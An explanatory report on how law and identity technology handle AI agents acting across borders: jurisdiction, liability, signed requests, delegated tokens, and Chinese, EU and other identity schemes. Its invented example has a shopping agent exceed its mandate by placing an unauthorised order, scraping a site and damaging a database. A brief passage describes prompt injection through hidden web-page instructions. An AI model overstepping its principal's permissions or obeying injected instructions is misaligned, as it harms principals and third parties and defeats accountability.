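# AI agents that act across borders under conflicting identity and liability laws

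## What changes when an AI agent acts in another country

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering goods, paying or sending requests to websites, with limited human direction. It can search shops in several countries for a camera, compare the offers and place an order without anyone having to approve each step. Law is still mostly national, so each country has its own rules on when a purchase binds the buyer, who pays for damage and who must identify themselves, and its courts and police work inside its own borders. When an agent working for someone in one country acts on a shop or website in another, both countries may claim that their law applies. Someone then has to work out which rules count and who can enforce them against the people involved.

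Software traded across borders long before AI agents did, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that agents differ in how they plan. An older automated program follows a path that its programmers fixed in advance, whereas a model works out an agent's next step as it goes, which makes the agent harder to predict. A company that programmed a trading system to buy in Tokyo knew it was doing business there, but the person behind an AI agent may find out which countries it has reached only afterwards, for example from a bill.

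### The people behind the software

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to create legal relations between someone else, the principal, and third parties. For example, a buyer who signs contracts for a client is an agent. An AI agent can do the same work, but Blycha and colleagues point out that no legal system yet treats an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue the software or send it to prison. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misstatements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

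A claim therefore has to be made against a person or a company, and a typical agent has several involved. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The deployer is the company that builds or offers the agent and runs it for users. The developer is the company that made the underlying AI model, and it may know nothing about the particular agent. The host owns the servers on which the agent runs. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a shop that receives its order or a website that receives its requests. One company can fill several of these roles, and each of them can be in a different country.

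An invented case shows how quickly the countries add up. Anna lives in Germany and uses a shopping agent. A company in Singapore sells the agent, which runs on the model of a developer in the United States. Anna asks it for camera prices and nothing else. Three things happen:

- The order: the agent buys a €900 camera from a seller in Japan.
- The copying: the agent copies 40,000 pages from a French price-comparison site.
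- The damage: a malformed message from the agent corrupts the Japanese seller's stock database, and the repair costs €50,000.

Anna is the principal, the Singapore company is the deployer, and the seller and the French site are counterparties. One request for prices already has links to five countries, and the host could add a sixth because its servers may be anywhere. Each act also raises different legal issues. The order may or may not have created a contract. The French site never had a contract with Anna and has no easily measured financial loss. The damage is a clear loss with a repair bill, and lawyers would handle it under tort law, the rules on compensation for harm outside a contract.

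### Four questions

Each of these acts raises the same four questions:

1. Who did it?
2. Who is liable?
3. Whose court decides, and under whose law?
4. Who can enforce the answer?

Finding out who did it requires attribution, which means linking the action to the agent that did it and to the legal person behind the agent. The Japanese seller has a corrupted database and, at best, a record of the messages it received, which may not name Anna or the Singapore company. According to Blycha and colleagues, today's technical protocols can prove that an agent exists and that it had permission to use some system, but they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. Proof that works in one country may also fail in another because countries have no agreements yet to accept each other's agent identities, according to a discussion of China's identity system for agents in *Accountable yet Anonymous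 AI Agents* (2026).

Liability for the order would be an open question even if every party's identity were known. A principal is bound when she has given the agent actual authority, expressly or by implication, but Anna asked only for prices. A principal can also be bound by ostensible authority, which arises when her own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent can act for her. It is unclear whether sending a shopping agent to a shop counts as such conduct. Blycha and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a digital credential that an agent presents, recording what it may do, could amount to a representation by the principal, even if the credential overstates what she allowed.

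The companies involved are also unsure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in its November 2026 share-offering documents that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for the user. In July an Asian payments industry body reported that the Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. No regional standard would therefore settle who is liable if a Singapore company's agent placed an unauthorised order with a Japanese shop. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, regulators in the EU and the UK largely agree that an organisation remains legally responsible for work it hands to an agent. But that principle does not settle how Anna, the Singapore company and the American developer should split a €50,000 bill, and national rules differ on this.

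When an AI agent acts within one country, there is hardly any question of which court should hear a dispute or which country's law applies. Blycha and colleagues list six questions that a legal system must be able to answer for every act of an agent, from who the principal is to how much compensation is due, but none of them is about which country's law supplies the answers. When an agent acts across a border, the answers to all six can depend on that. Lawyers use the term "applicable law" for the law that a court uses to decide a dispute, which need not be the court's own.

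Agents face a version of this problem before any dispute begins, because to act lawfully they have to know which law applies to them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that systems could work this out from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. In Anna's case, the user is in Germany, the deployer is in Singapore, and the contract could name somewhere else. None of these necessarily points to Japan, where the database is, or to France, where the copied site is.

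Suppose a Japanese court orders the Singapore company to pay the seller €50,000, but the company has no office, bank account or property in Japan. The seller has won the case but hasn't been paid, and under international law cannot simply send a Japanese bailiff to Singapore to enforce the judgment.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three kinds. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, defines prescriptive jurisdiction as the authority to set legal norms, adjudicative jurisdiction as the authority to decide competing claims, and enforcement jurisdiction as the authority to ensure compliance with the law. The division matters because states may often make rules and judge cases about events abroad but may hardly ever enforce the law there.

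The starting point is still the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship, in which Turkish nationals died. The judges allowed states wide discretion to apply their laws and courts to events outside their territory. They were stricter about enforcement, holding that a state may not use its power "in any form in the territory of another State" without a specific permission. Kamminga argues that the first part of the judgment overstates the freedom states have in practice, because a state needs a sufficient connection to a foreign event before it makes rules about it.

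Several overlapping kinds of connection can give a state jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals and companies do abroad. Many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed this principle in competition cases, and Germany, France and the EU have since used it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. For the damage in Anna's case, Japan can base a claim on the corrupted database, Singapore on the company, and Germany on the person on its territory who started the agent. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains that these grounds have no formal ranking, so several states can have valid claims over one act.

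In 2013 an American court accepted jurisdiction in a foreign bribery case because emails had passed through a server in the United States. Ryngaert finds such reasoning problematic because people cannot foresee that an incidental contact will subject them to a country's law. The objection is stronger for AI agents. An agent searching for prices may exchange messages with servers in a dozen countries, and if each incidental contact were enough, every one of those countries could claim that its law governs the search.

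The limits on which courts may judge a dispute are looser still. In private disputes, one state's courts can apply another state's law, so a German court could hear the Japanese seller's claim and decide it under Japanese law. Governments seldom protest when a foreign court takes such a case, but their own courts may refuse to recognise the judgment if they think the foreign court overreached.

Enforcement works differently because it requires someone to do something physical or coercive in a particular place. Japan's parliament can write a rule without taking over the role of any official in Singapore, but a Japanese officer who seized a server there would be exercising a power that belongs to Singapore's officials. Such action is unlawful without the host state's consent, a point of law that Kamminga describes as quite straightforward. States do consent through treaties and, within the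 EU, through a regulation under which member states enforce each other's civil judgments. However, Western states increasingly order companies within their reach to hand over digital evidence stored on foreign servers, and Ryngaert regards the legality of these orders as unresolved.

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to websites abroad, but it is hard to enforce there. The Act requires measures including age checks and assessments of illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom fines websites that fail to comply. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director for online safety reported 31 fines against 11 providers, for more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount. Where a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it must find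 people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment, and some providers have incorporated in places where the company register reveals little about them.

One of the fined sites, the American message board 4chan, sued Ofcom in Washington in 2025 to stop it from enforcing the Act. While the case was pending, Ofcom imposed £520,000 in penalties on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in September because Ofcom is protected by foreign sovereign immunity, which shields states and their agencies from suits in other countries' courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). In non-binding remarks quoted in Byrne (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, the judge said that collecting from 4chan would probably require American courts, which generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate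 the US Constitution. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, also interprets testimony by Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, as an admission of defeat, but she told members of Parliament only that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money.

Ofcom can still ask a British court for measures that cut off a site's British income or block the site in Britain, though Griffiths notes that an unpaid fine alone is not enough to obtain them.

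### Rules that differ and rules that collide

Two countries' laws can differ without conflicting, though people often describe such differences as conflicts. The EU requires a conformity assessment before certain AI systems go on sale, while American state laws, according to Chambers, require no approval before deployment. A company can obey both by doing the assessment, although this costs money.

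American courts call it a "true conflict" when one country's law requires what another's prohibits. In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen state attorneys general accused foreign reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, of conspiring to push certain environmental insurance policies off the American market. The London reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain. The U.S. Supreme Court found no true conflict, by five votes to four, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law prohibited. The four dissenters wanted to weigh both countries' interests and would have deferred to Britain, where most of the conduct took place.

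The majority's test is narrow, and defendants seldom meet it. Chinese vitamin makers met it when an American appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against them on the ground that Chinese law required them to coordinate prices. *Throwback Thursday*, an essay by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on *Hartford*, criticises that decision. According to the essay, a company that pleads foreign compulsion should have to show that it would probably have faced severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

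Governments sometimes make their laws conflict with another country's on purpose. In 1996, the EU responded to American laws whose reach abroad was contested by adopting a blocking statute, which forbids people to comply with another country's measures. Agents could also face conflicts that nobody planned, for instance if one country required an agent to state its principal's name and another forbade the deployer to send that name abroad.

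Most of the conflicts Anna faces are of the milder kind. If German law would release her from the camera purchase and Japanese law would hold her to it, the choice of law decides whether she or the seller loses €900. This is still not a true conflict in the *Hartford* sense, because the two countries have not ordered her to do incompatible things. Where the rules do conflict in that sense, the deployer can also avoid the country altogether, as some websites already do by blocking British visitors. An agent could likewise decline to order from a shop in a country whose rules it cannot satisfy, provided that it detects the conflict before it places the order.

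## How an agent's action is traced to a person or company

After the agent's message corrupts its stock database, the Japanese seller has a server log with the text of the message, the time it arrived and the network address it came from. The address may belong to a hosting company that rents out thousands of machines. To find someone who can pay for the repair, the seller has to link the message to an agent and the agent to a legal person. Either link can be missing. The seller may be able to prove from the log that a certain agent sent the message, but not know who runs that agent. Or a register may list the Singapore company as the operator of an agent that nobody can connect to the message.

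### From the action to the agent

A request to a website can name the software that sent it, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attacker can copy the name. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The operator gives the agent two matching long numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. For every request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign details such as the destination, the time and a number that it never uses again. The receiver checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the request, and nobody has altered the signed details since. If a thief copies the whole request and sends it again, the receiver can reject it because it has already seen the number. The web standard HTTP Message Signatures covers selected parts of a message in this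 way, according to *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026).

Signatures help an investigator only if someone keeps them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes logs in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that nobody can change an old entry undetected. It also reports that no common format for such logs has caught on. In Anna's case the seller has one log, the Singapore company has another and the host may have a third. The seller cannot compare them unless the others cooperate or a court order can be enforced against them abroad.

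### Four meanings of "identity"

Engineers use the word "identity" for four different things, which Otsuka and colleagues separate:

| Identity | What it covers | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model itself | The American developer's model, which many other companies may also use |
| Configured agent | The model together with its instructions, tools and credentials | The Singapore company's shopping agent |
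| Running process | One copy of the program running on one server | The copy that handled Anna's request |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do | Anna's permission to look up prices |

Proving one of these establishes little about the others. SPIFFE, a system for identifying programs in data centres, gives a running process a short-lived certificate after checking facts such as the account it runs under. The seller could use the certificate to trace whoever runs the server, but it contains nothing about Anna. The model's name identifies only its developer.

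The proposal to give AI systems their own IDs goes back to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, who wanted one for each "instance", roughly one user's session with a system. Existing identifiers were inadequate because a user account does not distinguish between two agents of the same user, and an access key for one service does not identify an agent to another. The proposed ID could link to the deployer's name, earlier incidents and the instance that created the current one. If one instance creates hundreds of others to run an influence campaign, investigators could follow those links back to the original. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact real people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without an ID.

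### From the agent to its principal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a legal person. Someone first verifies a legal identity, then links it to the agent or to its actions. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which a registry connects to a driver. Passers-by cannot read the driver's name off the plate, and the identity behind an agent could likewise be open only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. A trace request is a demand by a court or authority to learn who is behind an agent.

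The simplest way to tie an agent to a person or company is to register it. *AICID* (2026) proposes a public register for AI systems that write scientific papers. To register a system, an operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use, so the record would link a paper with fabricated data to a responsible person. But the login proves only control of a researcher's account, which is weaker evidence of identity than a passport check.

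Registration establishes who answers for an agent in general. It does not show that this person allowed a particular act, and for that engineers use a delegated access token, usually under a standard called OAuth. It works like this:

1. Anna logs in to a service that holds her account and approves a limited request, such as reading her saved addresses for one hour.
2. The service's authorisation server issues a token, a signed record of what she approved and when it expires.
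3. The agent sends the token along with each request.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission, and refuses anything outside it.

Anna never gives the agent her password, and she can withdraw the token without changing that password. But if the agent reuses a token issued for her, the receiving service's log shows only Anna, as if she had acted herself. Otsuka and colleagues describe a remedy called token exchange. The agent presents Anna's token together with its own credential, and the authorisation server issues a new token that names Anna and the agent in separate fields. The receiving service can then record that the agent acted for Anna.

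A related method covers approvals needed after Anna has closed her browser. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission to buy, the server sends a prompt to her phone, and the agent gets a token only if she accepts. If the shop had required this for the €900 camera, there would be a record of whether she agreed. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the method can work for agents that act thousands of times a day, because people would have to approve too many requests.

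### Passing authority down a chain of agents

An agent often gives parts of its task to other agents. Anna's shopping agent might use one sub-agent to search Japanese shops and another to compare prices, and those sub-agents can use further agents. Each agent needs some authority to do its part.

Engineers broadly agree that an agent should pass on only permissions it has itself, so authority shrinks or stays the same at every step. Under this rule, if Anna allows only price searches, no sub-agent can hold permission to place an order, however long the chain becomes.

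The rule that permissions cannot grow as they are delegated helps contain damage. A sub-agent that summarises documents should not inherit the power to change them, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes. The rule also matters for evidence, because if permissions could grow along the chain, a valid token at the end would not prove what the principal had originally allowed.

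*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software can enforce this. Each agent that passes on authority signs the narrower token it issues. The checker works back from the last token to the original grant, confirming at each step that the signature is valid, the permissions did not widen and nobody has revoked the token. The chain is valid only if every step passes at the same moment. If the Japanese shop had required such a chain, it would have refused the camera order, because nobody in the chain could have held permission to buy.

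Ordinary token exchange can record who acted for whom, but the infrastructure does not compute a narrower permission at each step, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may even end up with wider permissions than an earlier agent in the chain held.

Narrowing an agent's permissions does not prevent every harm, even when it works. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent email confidential files to a stranger. Narrowing would not have saved the seller's database either. Anna had allowed requests for a shop's prices, so the malformed message would have passed every check.

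### Where the chain breaks

Tracing most often fails because several agents use the same key. The log then shows only the key, and nobody outside the organisation can tell which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people.

They take these figures from a survey for Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. Gravitee (2026) describes a poll of 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents. Another Gravitee release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, adds that the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, all at firms with at least 250 employees. However, The Nexus Guard's blog post *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials.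 Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity* credits the same percentages to a report by AGAT Software and gives a sample of over 900, so the sample size is uncertain. The post also presents the 45.6% as the share of technical teams that use shared keys when one agent logs in to another. On that reading, the two percentages measure different things, and a firm could belong to both groups. Both are also shares of organisations or teams, not of agents.

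Other surveys had similar results. In one by Aembit, reported by Security Point Break (2026), 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic accounts for agents, 31% said that agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity, and 68% could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Ownership is often unclear too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organisations had agents running that they did not know about, and in another of its surveys only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Security vendors paid for several of these surveys and profit from worrying answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

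Sub-agents can also make an action harder to trace. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies exchange tasks, each step is a new request, and the intermediary appears as the caller. If Anna's agent had hired a stock-checking agent from a company in Brazil, the seller's log would list the Brazilian company's agent as the caller instead of Anna's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a sub-agent may also call a service with a credential that identifies the server software instead of the user. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal proof that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

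An agent and its credentials are data, so anyone with access can run a hundred copies that all present the same key. This hardly matters to the seller if all the copies belong to the Singapore company, which is responsible for them anyway, but it does matter if a former employee runs one at home. Special hardware can tie a key to one protected environment on one machine, which makes copying harder, but Otsuka and colleagues do not think it solves the problem.

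When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the records lead investigators to the victim. In 2026 the web company Vercel disclosed a breach that began when an employee adopted an outside AI tool. Malware later compromised the tool's vendor, and a token with too many permissions gave access to Vercel's internal systems, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*. Signed requests help because a stolen token is useless without the matching private key. They do not help if an attacker takes over the agent itself, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. The agent then signs the attacker's request with its real key, and the log attributes the request to the person the agent acts for.

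A paid front person defeats the system without breaking its technology. He registers an agent under his own passport and gives the keys to a stranger. The signature is valid, the register entry is authentic, and a trace request returns a real name. But the person named may have no money, live in a third country and know nothing about what the agent did.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss how people hide behind companies that own other companies. They expect even harmless users to prefer being hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability. Company law can require companies to disclose their real owners, but *How to Count AIs* notes that many American states do not require this of limited liability companies and that federal reporting rules now exempt companies formed in the United States. Disclosure rules also depend on companies answering honestly.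 Investigators who suspect a front company have to use ordinary fraud investigation methods, such as finding out who pays for the servers, and may need banks and hosting providers in several countries to cooperate.

### How far the technical standards have got

OAuth largely solves delegation from one person to one agent, and SPIFFE certificates already work in production. But in April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain of delegation trace authority back to the human who first granted it.

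The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for tracing agents to the people or organisations behind them. One from March 2026 combines process certificates, signed requests and OAuth, and ties each agent to a human or organisational owner. Its security section still read "TODO Security". Another, HDP, defines a signed chain that records how authority passed from a human through each agent, according to *InterSAGE* (2026). Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no official approval. In September, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* still described tokens that preserve the whole chain as early proposals.

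In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents and published a concept paper on agent identity, which was open for comment until 2 April. The paper's five areas of work include authentication and non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops a party from later denying what it did. As of April, there was no guidance on how to build any of this.

Industry protocols have developed faster but offer weaker guarantees. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card listing its name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but no independent party checks whether its contents are true.

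Even with a finished standard, the Japanese shop would receive a token from a Singapore company it has never heard of. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a service in this position usually has no reason to trust the issuer and no shared vocabulary for interpreting the token's permissions. State-run identity systems could provide that trust within one country, but their rules differ between countries. Blycha and colleagues also stress that permission to use a system is not the same as legal responsibility for the result.

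### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues propose to close that last gap with company law. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, which is all the Japanese seller needs. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward an AI or punish it for misbehaving.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough because people cannot foresee or supervise everything a capable agent does. When a shop employee commits a murder, the law may hold the employer liable, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent it. Punishing an AI requires knowing which AI to punish. They compare the problem to identical twins, where if one always gets the blame, the other has no reason to behave. With AI, even the number of agents is unclear. An agent that makes seventeen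 copies of itself could count as one agent or seventeen, depending on whether the copies share its goals.

The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. At its founding, a managing AI would receive a master key and could issue narrower tokens to other AIs, such as one allowing purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record the company's public keys and the identity of its owners, so a shop could check a signature in a fraction of a second. As with a credit card, the shop would normally not learn who the owner is, but investigators could. Any act under a valid token would count as the company's own, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions.

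This solves much of the problem of tracing an action to a person or company, because a court no longer has to work out which copy or sub-agent did what. It does so by making the company bear the risk of stolen or carelessly shared keys.

The argument about thick identity is more speculative, and there are no A-corps yet on which to test it. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs whose goals they trust, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving companies would behave like single agents with coherent goals. However, an agent that needs money for only one task and has no plans afterwards would have little to lose from a fine.

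Limited liability is another weakness of A-corps. Their owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so the seller could use the registry to identify Anna or the Singapore company and still not recover the €50,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or is used to hide fraud, and they want courts to do so readily with A-corps.

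One proposal is to require agents by law to register before taking economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check their credentials. It assumes that voluntary registration is unlikely to work, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and many shops would rather not ask who is behind an agent. The laws would bind only in the countries that passed them, and someone with a valid passport could still register as a front for the real owner.

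## How national identity rules for agents differ and collide

A government can verify the identity of an agent's principal and vouch for it, as it does with passports. China has built a state system that does this for agents. The EU is introducing digital wallets for people and companies, but agents cannot yet hold them. Singapore and the United States rely on voluntary guidance. The approaches differ most in who can see the principal's name.

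### China's split between two agencies

Commercial identity services for agents usually tie each agent to a named person or company, whose name the service operator can see. China's state system hides the name from every business involved but lets the authorities recover it. Its builders describe the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* and disclose their interest in it. The lead author, Yifan He, heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns a share of the joint venture that runs it. The other three authors work for state bodies that supply parts of the system.

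Mei, an invented user in Shanghai who runs an agent on her own computer, would go through these steps:

1. She opens an application of the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning commission. It sends her on to the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies her identity, including with a face scan.
2. The ministry tells SIC that she is a real person and passes on a reference number, but not her name. SIC always gets the same number for Mei, while any other service would get a different one.
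3. She installs a connector program from SIC. SIC registers her agent's public key and issues a signed credential, which shows that a verified person stands behind the agent.
4. When the agent calls a service that demands proof, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it, without learning who Mei is.

Mei goes through the identity check once, but she has to link each new agent separately. The builders want this extra step because it is when she knowingly accepts responsibility for the agent. Sub-agents that share her connector also share the agent's key, so an action can be traced to Mei but not to the particular agent that acted. If the principal is a company, the national register of organisations replaces the ministry. The body that runs China's .cn domain also gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address.

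Only the reference number connects the ministry's record of Mei's name to SIC's record of her agents, and neither body has the other's record. If Mei's agent corrupts a shop's database, the shop cannot look her up. A legal authority first has to make SIC hand over the reference number behind the agent, and then make the ministry name the person it belongs to. Lawyers and engineers call this arrangement escrowed anonymity, which means that a person is anonymous to everyone except an authority that can lawfully have their identity revealed.

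The design protects Mei from businesses. A shop never has her name, so it cannot leak or sell it, and a court order against the shop would turn up only the agent's pseudonymous records. A thief or corrupt official with access to one agency's database gets half of the link, but a thief with both databases could join them, because the same reference number appears in each and no secret key protects the match.

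Protection against the state is much weaker, as the builders concede. Both agencies belong to one state, which can lawfully compel both. Only law and policy guard against improper demands, because the software cannot block them. Neither agency would tell Mei that she had been traced, and neither would know that the other had identified someone. Each can log its own step, but no oversight body may currently combine the two logs, because anyone who did so would hold both halves of the secret. The separation that protects Mei's privacy therefore also makes systematic abuse harder to detect. The builders propose an independent body with power over both agencies, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, but the system has none of these yet.

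SIC could also build a profile of Mei without knowing her name, because all her agents share one reference number. Shops could build a similar profile of a single agent by pooling their records under its public address. If the agent books appointments for one household, the bookings alone may reveal whose agent it is.

The state can also block Mei's agents through SIC, which can block everything linked to her reference number. Services will then reject her agents the next time they call. A platform that bans one of her agents cannot stop her from returning with another, because it cannot tell that both are hers. Under the current procedure, SIC may block her agents only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. The builders have not settled which agencies qualify or how Mei could appeal.

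They defend the tracing channel by arguing that no major jurisdiction permits completely untraceable digital financial or contractual activity at scale, so the only real choice is how to limit tracing. But letting courts demand whatever records exist, as many countries do, is different from creating a record of everyone in advance. One of the builders' examples, the EU's Data Retention Directive, made telecoms companies store records of everybody's communications, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2014 because it interfered too much with privacy.

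The Chinese system is less sweeping than it may sound. Linking an agent is voluntary under present law, although the pressure to do it will grow if more services require the credential. The ministry's identity service was also not made for agents. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which governs the service and took effect in July 2025, lets people obtain a string of letters and digits that stands for their identity online without containing it in readable form. The system's builders adopted this anonymous mode and added the link to agents.

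The agent system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, but as of early December there appear to be no public reports that it has. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a delay, since a state system can start quietly, but it means outsiders have no data on how often the authorities trace people. The builders have promised to publish the number of traces if the government allows it, and say they would not treat a count of zero as proof that the design works.

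### Two other Chinese schemes

News reports about "digital ID cards" for Chinese agents mostly concern GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven standards for connecting agents to one another that China's market regulator released in June 2026. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes them as a common framework for how agents identify themselves, find each other, collaborate and use outside tools. The standards include a format for an agent's identity code and rules for managing identities. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the regulator expects shared components to cut companies' development costs.

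The standards are voluntary guidance, but they are already in use. The organisers of a July event in Beijing had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Yicai also reports plans to promote the standards abroad, including outreach to Southeast Asia and Russian and Arabic versions to follow the English one. If foreign companies adopted the format, their agents could have codes that are readable in China even though China had not checked who their principals were.

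The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs a third scheme. In October it began trial operation of a network that registers agents, checks their identities and resolves their addresses, and it invited outside companies and universities to apply, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. It is unclear how the three schemes fit together, or whether a shop that accepts a code from one will accept credentials from another. Only the system that SIC and the ministry run is known to split the principal's identity between two agencies.

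### The EU's user-held wallet

The EU's identity rules start from the person instead of the agent. The 2024 revision of eIDAS, the regulation on electronic identity, requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds credentials such as an ID or a diploma. Users decide what to show each time, so a buyer can prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

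eIDAS grades national identity schemes as low, substantial or high according to how reliably they establish who someone is, as *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) explains. The wallet can hold credentials from private issuers too, but *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) notes that these carry less legal weight, because the regulation formally recognises only the state-backed identity data for electronic identification. A member state must also withdraw a compromised wallet if nobody has fixed the problem within three months of its suspension. European governments therefore have some power to cut a person off as well, though for a security failure and under published conditions.

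Anna can get a wallet but her agent cannot, because the EU's identity framework covers only people and legal entities, as Blycha and colleagues point out. They suggest using a credential that already exists in EU law, the electronic attestation of attributes, to record what an agent may do under the authority of an identified owner. A shop could then verify the record against a trusted issuer. The owner's identity would come from the national system she already uses, such as Singapore's Singpass or India's Aadhaar.

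In Europe, the WE BUILD consortium recommends that the EU bring agents into its wallet system, with an early focus on payments, according to Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets*. A draft law on company wallets is closer to adoption. It would let a company create and pass on mandates, which are signed records of who may act for it, but only for authorised representatives.

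National law would still govern the legal effect of such a mandate. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU Council gives initial green light to digital wallets for businesses* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted in its June 2026 position that the authorisation system would not affect powers of attorney under national or EU law. Even once the EU law is in force, a German and a French court could therefore read the same signed mandate differently. EU leaders wanted a final agreement before the end of 2026, but talks could start only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*.

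### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It holds organisations accountable for what their agents do and advises them to limit an agent's powers before using it, give it an identity that can be traced to someone responsible, and have people approve important steps. The company behind Anna's agent could follow all of this and still have no state-backed credential to show the Japanese shop, because the framework covers how companies manage their agents internally.

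In the United States, NIST writes standards but has no general power to make companies use them. The country also has no national identity card that an agent's credential could refer to. States issue driving licences, and private companies do most online identity checks. A shop that wants to know who is behind an American agent will therefore probably have to rely on a company's assurance. That assurance may be reliable, but a foreign court or regulator would have no public body to ask about it.

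### Three ways to control who can learn the name

The builders of the Chinese system compare it with two alternatives. In the first, users hold their own credentials, as in the EU. In the second, which they call cryptographic-threshold, several parties each hold part of a secret key, and a minimum number must cooperate to reveal a name. If five bodies held shares and three were needed, two dishonest ones could not learn the name.

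| Design | Who can reveal the principal | Main strength | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held wallet | The user, each time | The user controls disclosure | She can refuse, and no tracing channel exists if she does |
| State escrow | An authority that compels the agencies holding the halves | Tracing works without the user's cooperation | The state can compel every agency involved |
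| Cryptographic threshold | A minimum number of key holders together | Mathematics blocks a trace without enough holders | Running the shared keys nationally is hard, and the state would probably appoint the holders |

The builders accept that the threshold design resists abuse better than their own. They decided against it because the ministry's service already returned anonymous results, and shared keys would have meant rebuilding that service nationwide. Spreading the key shares over several countries would stop any government from tracing people alone, but it would also give foreign bodies a veto over ordinary police investigations, which few governments would accept.

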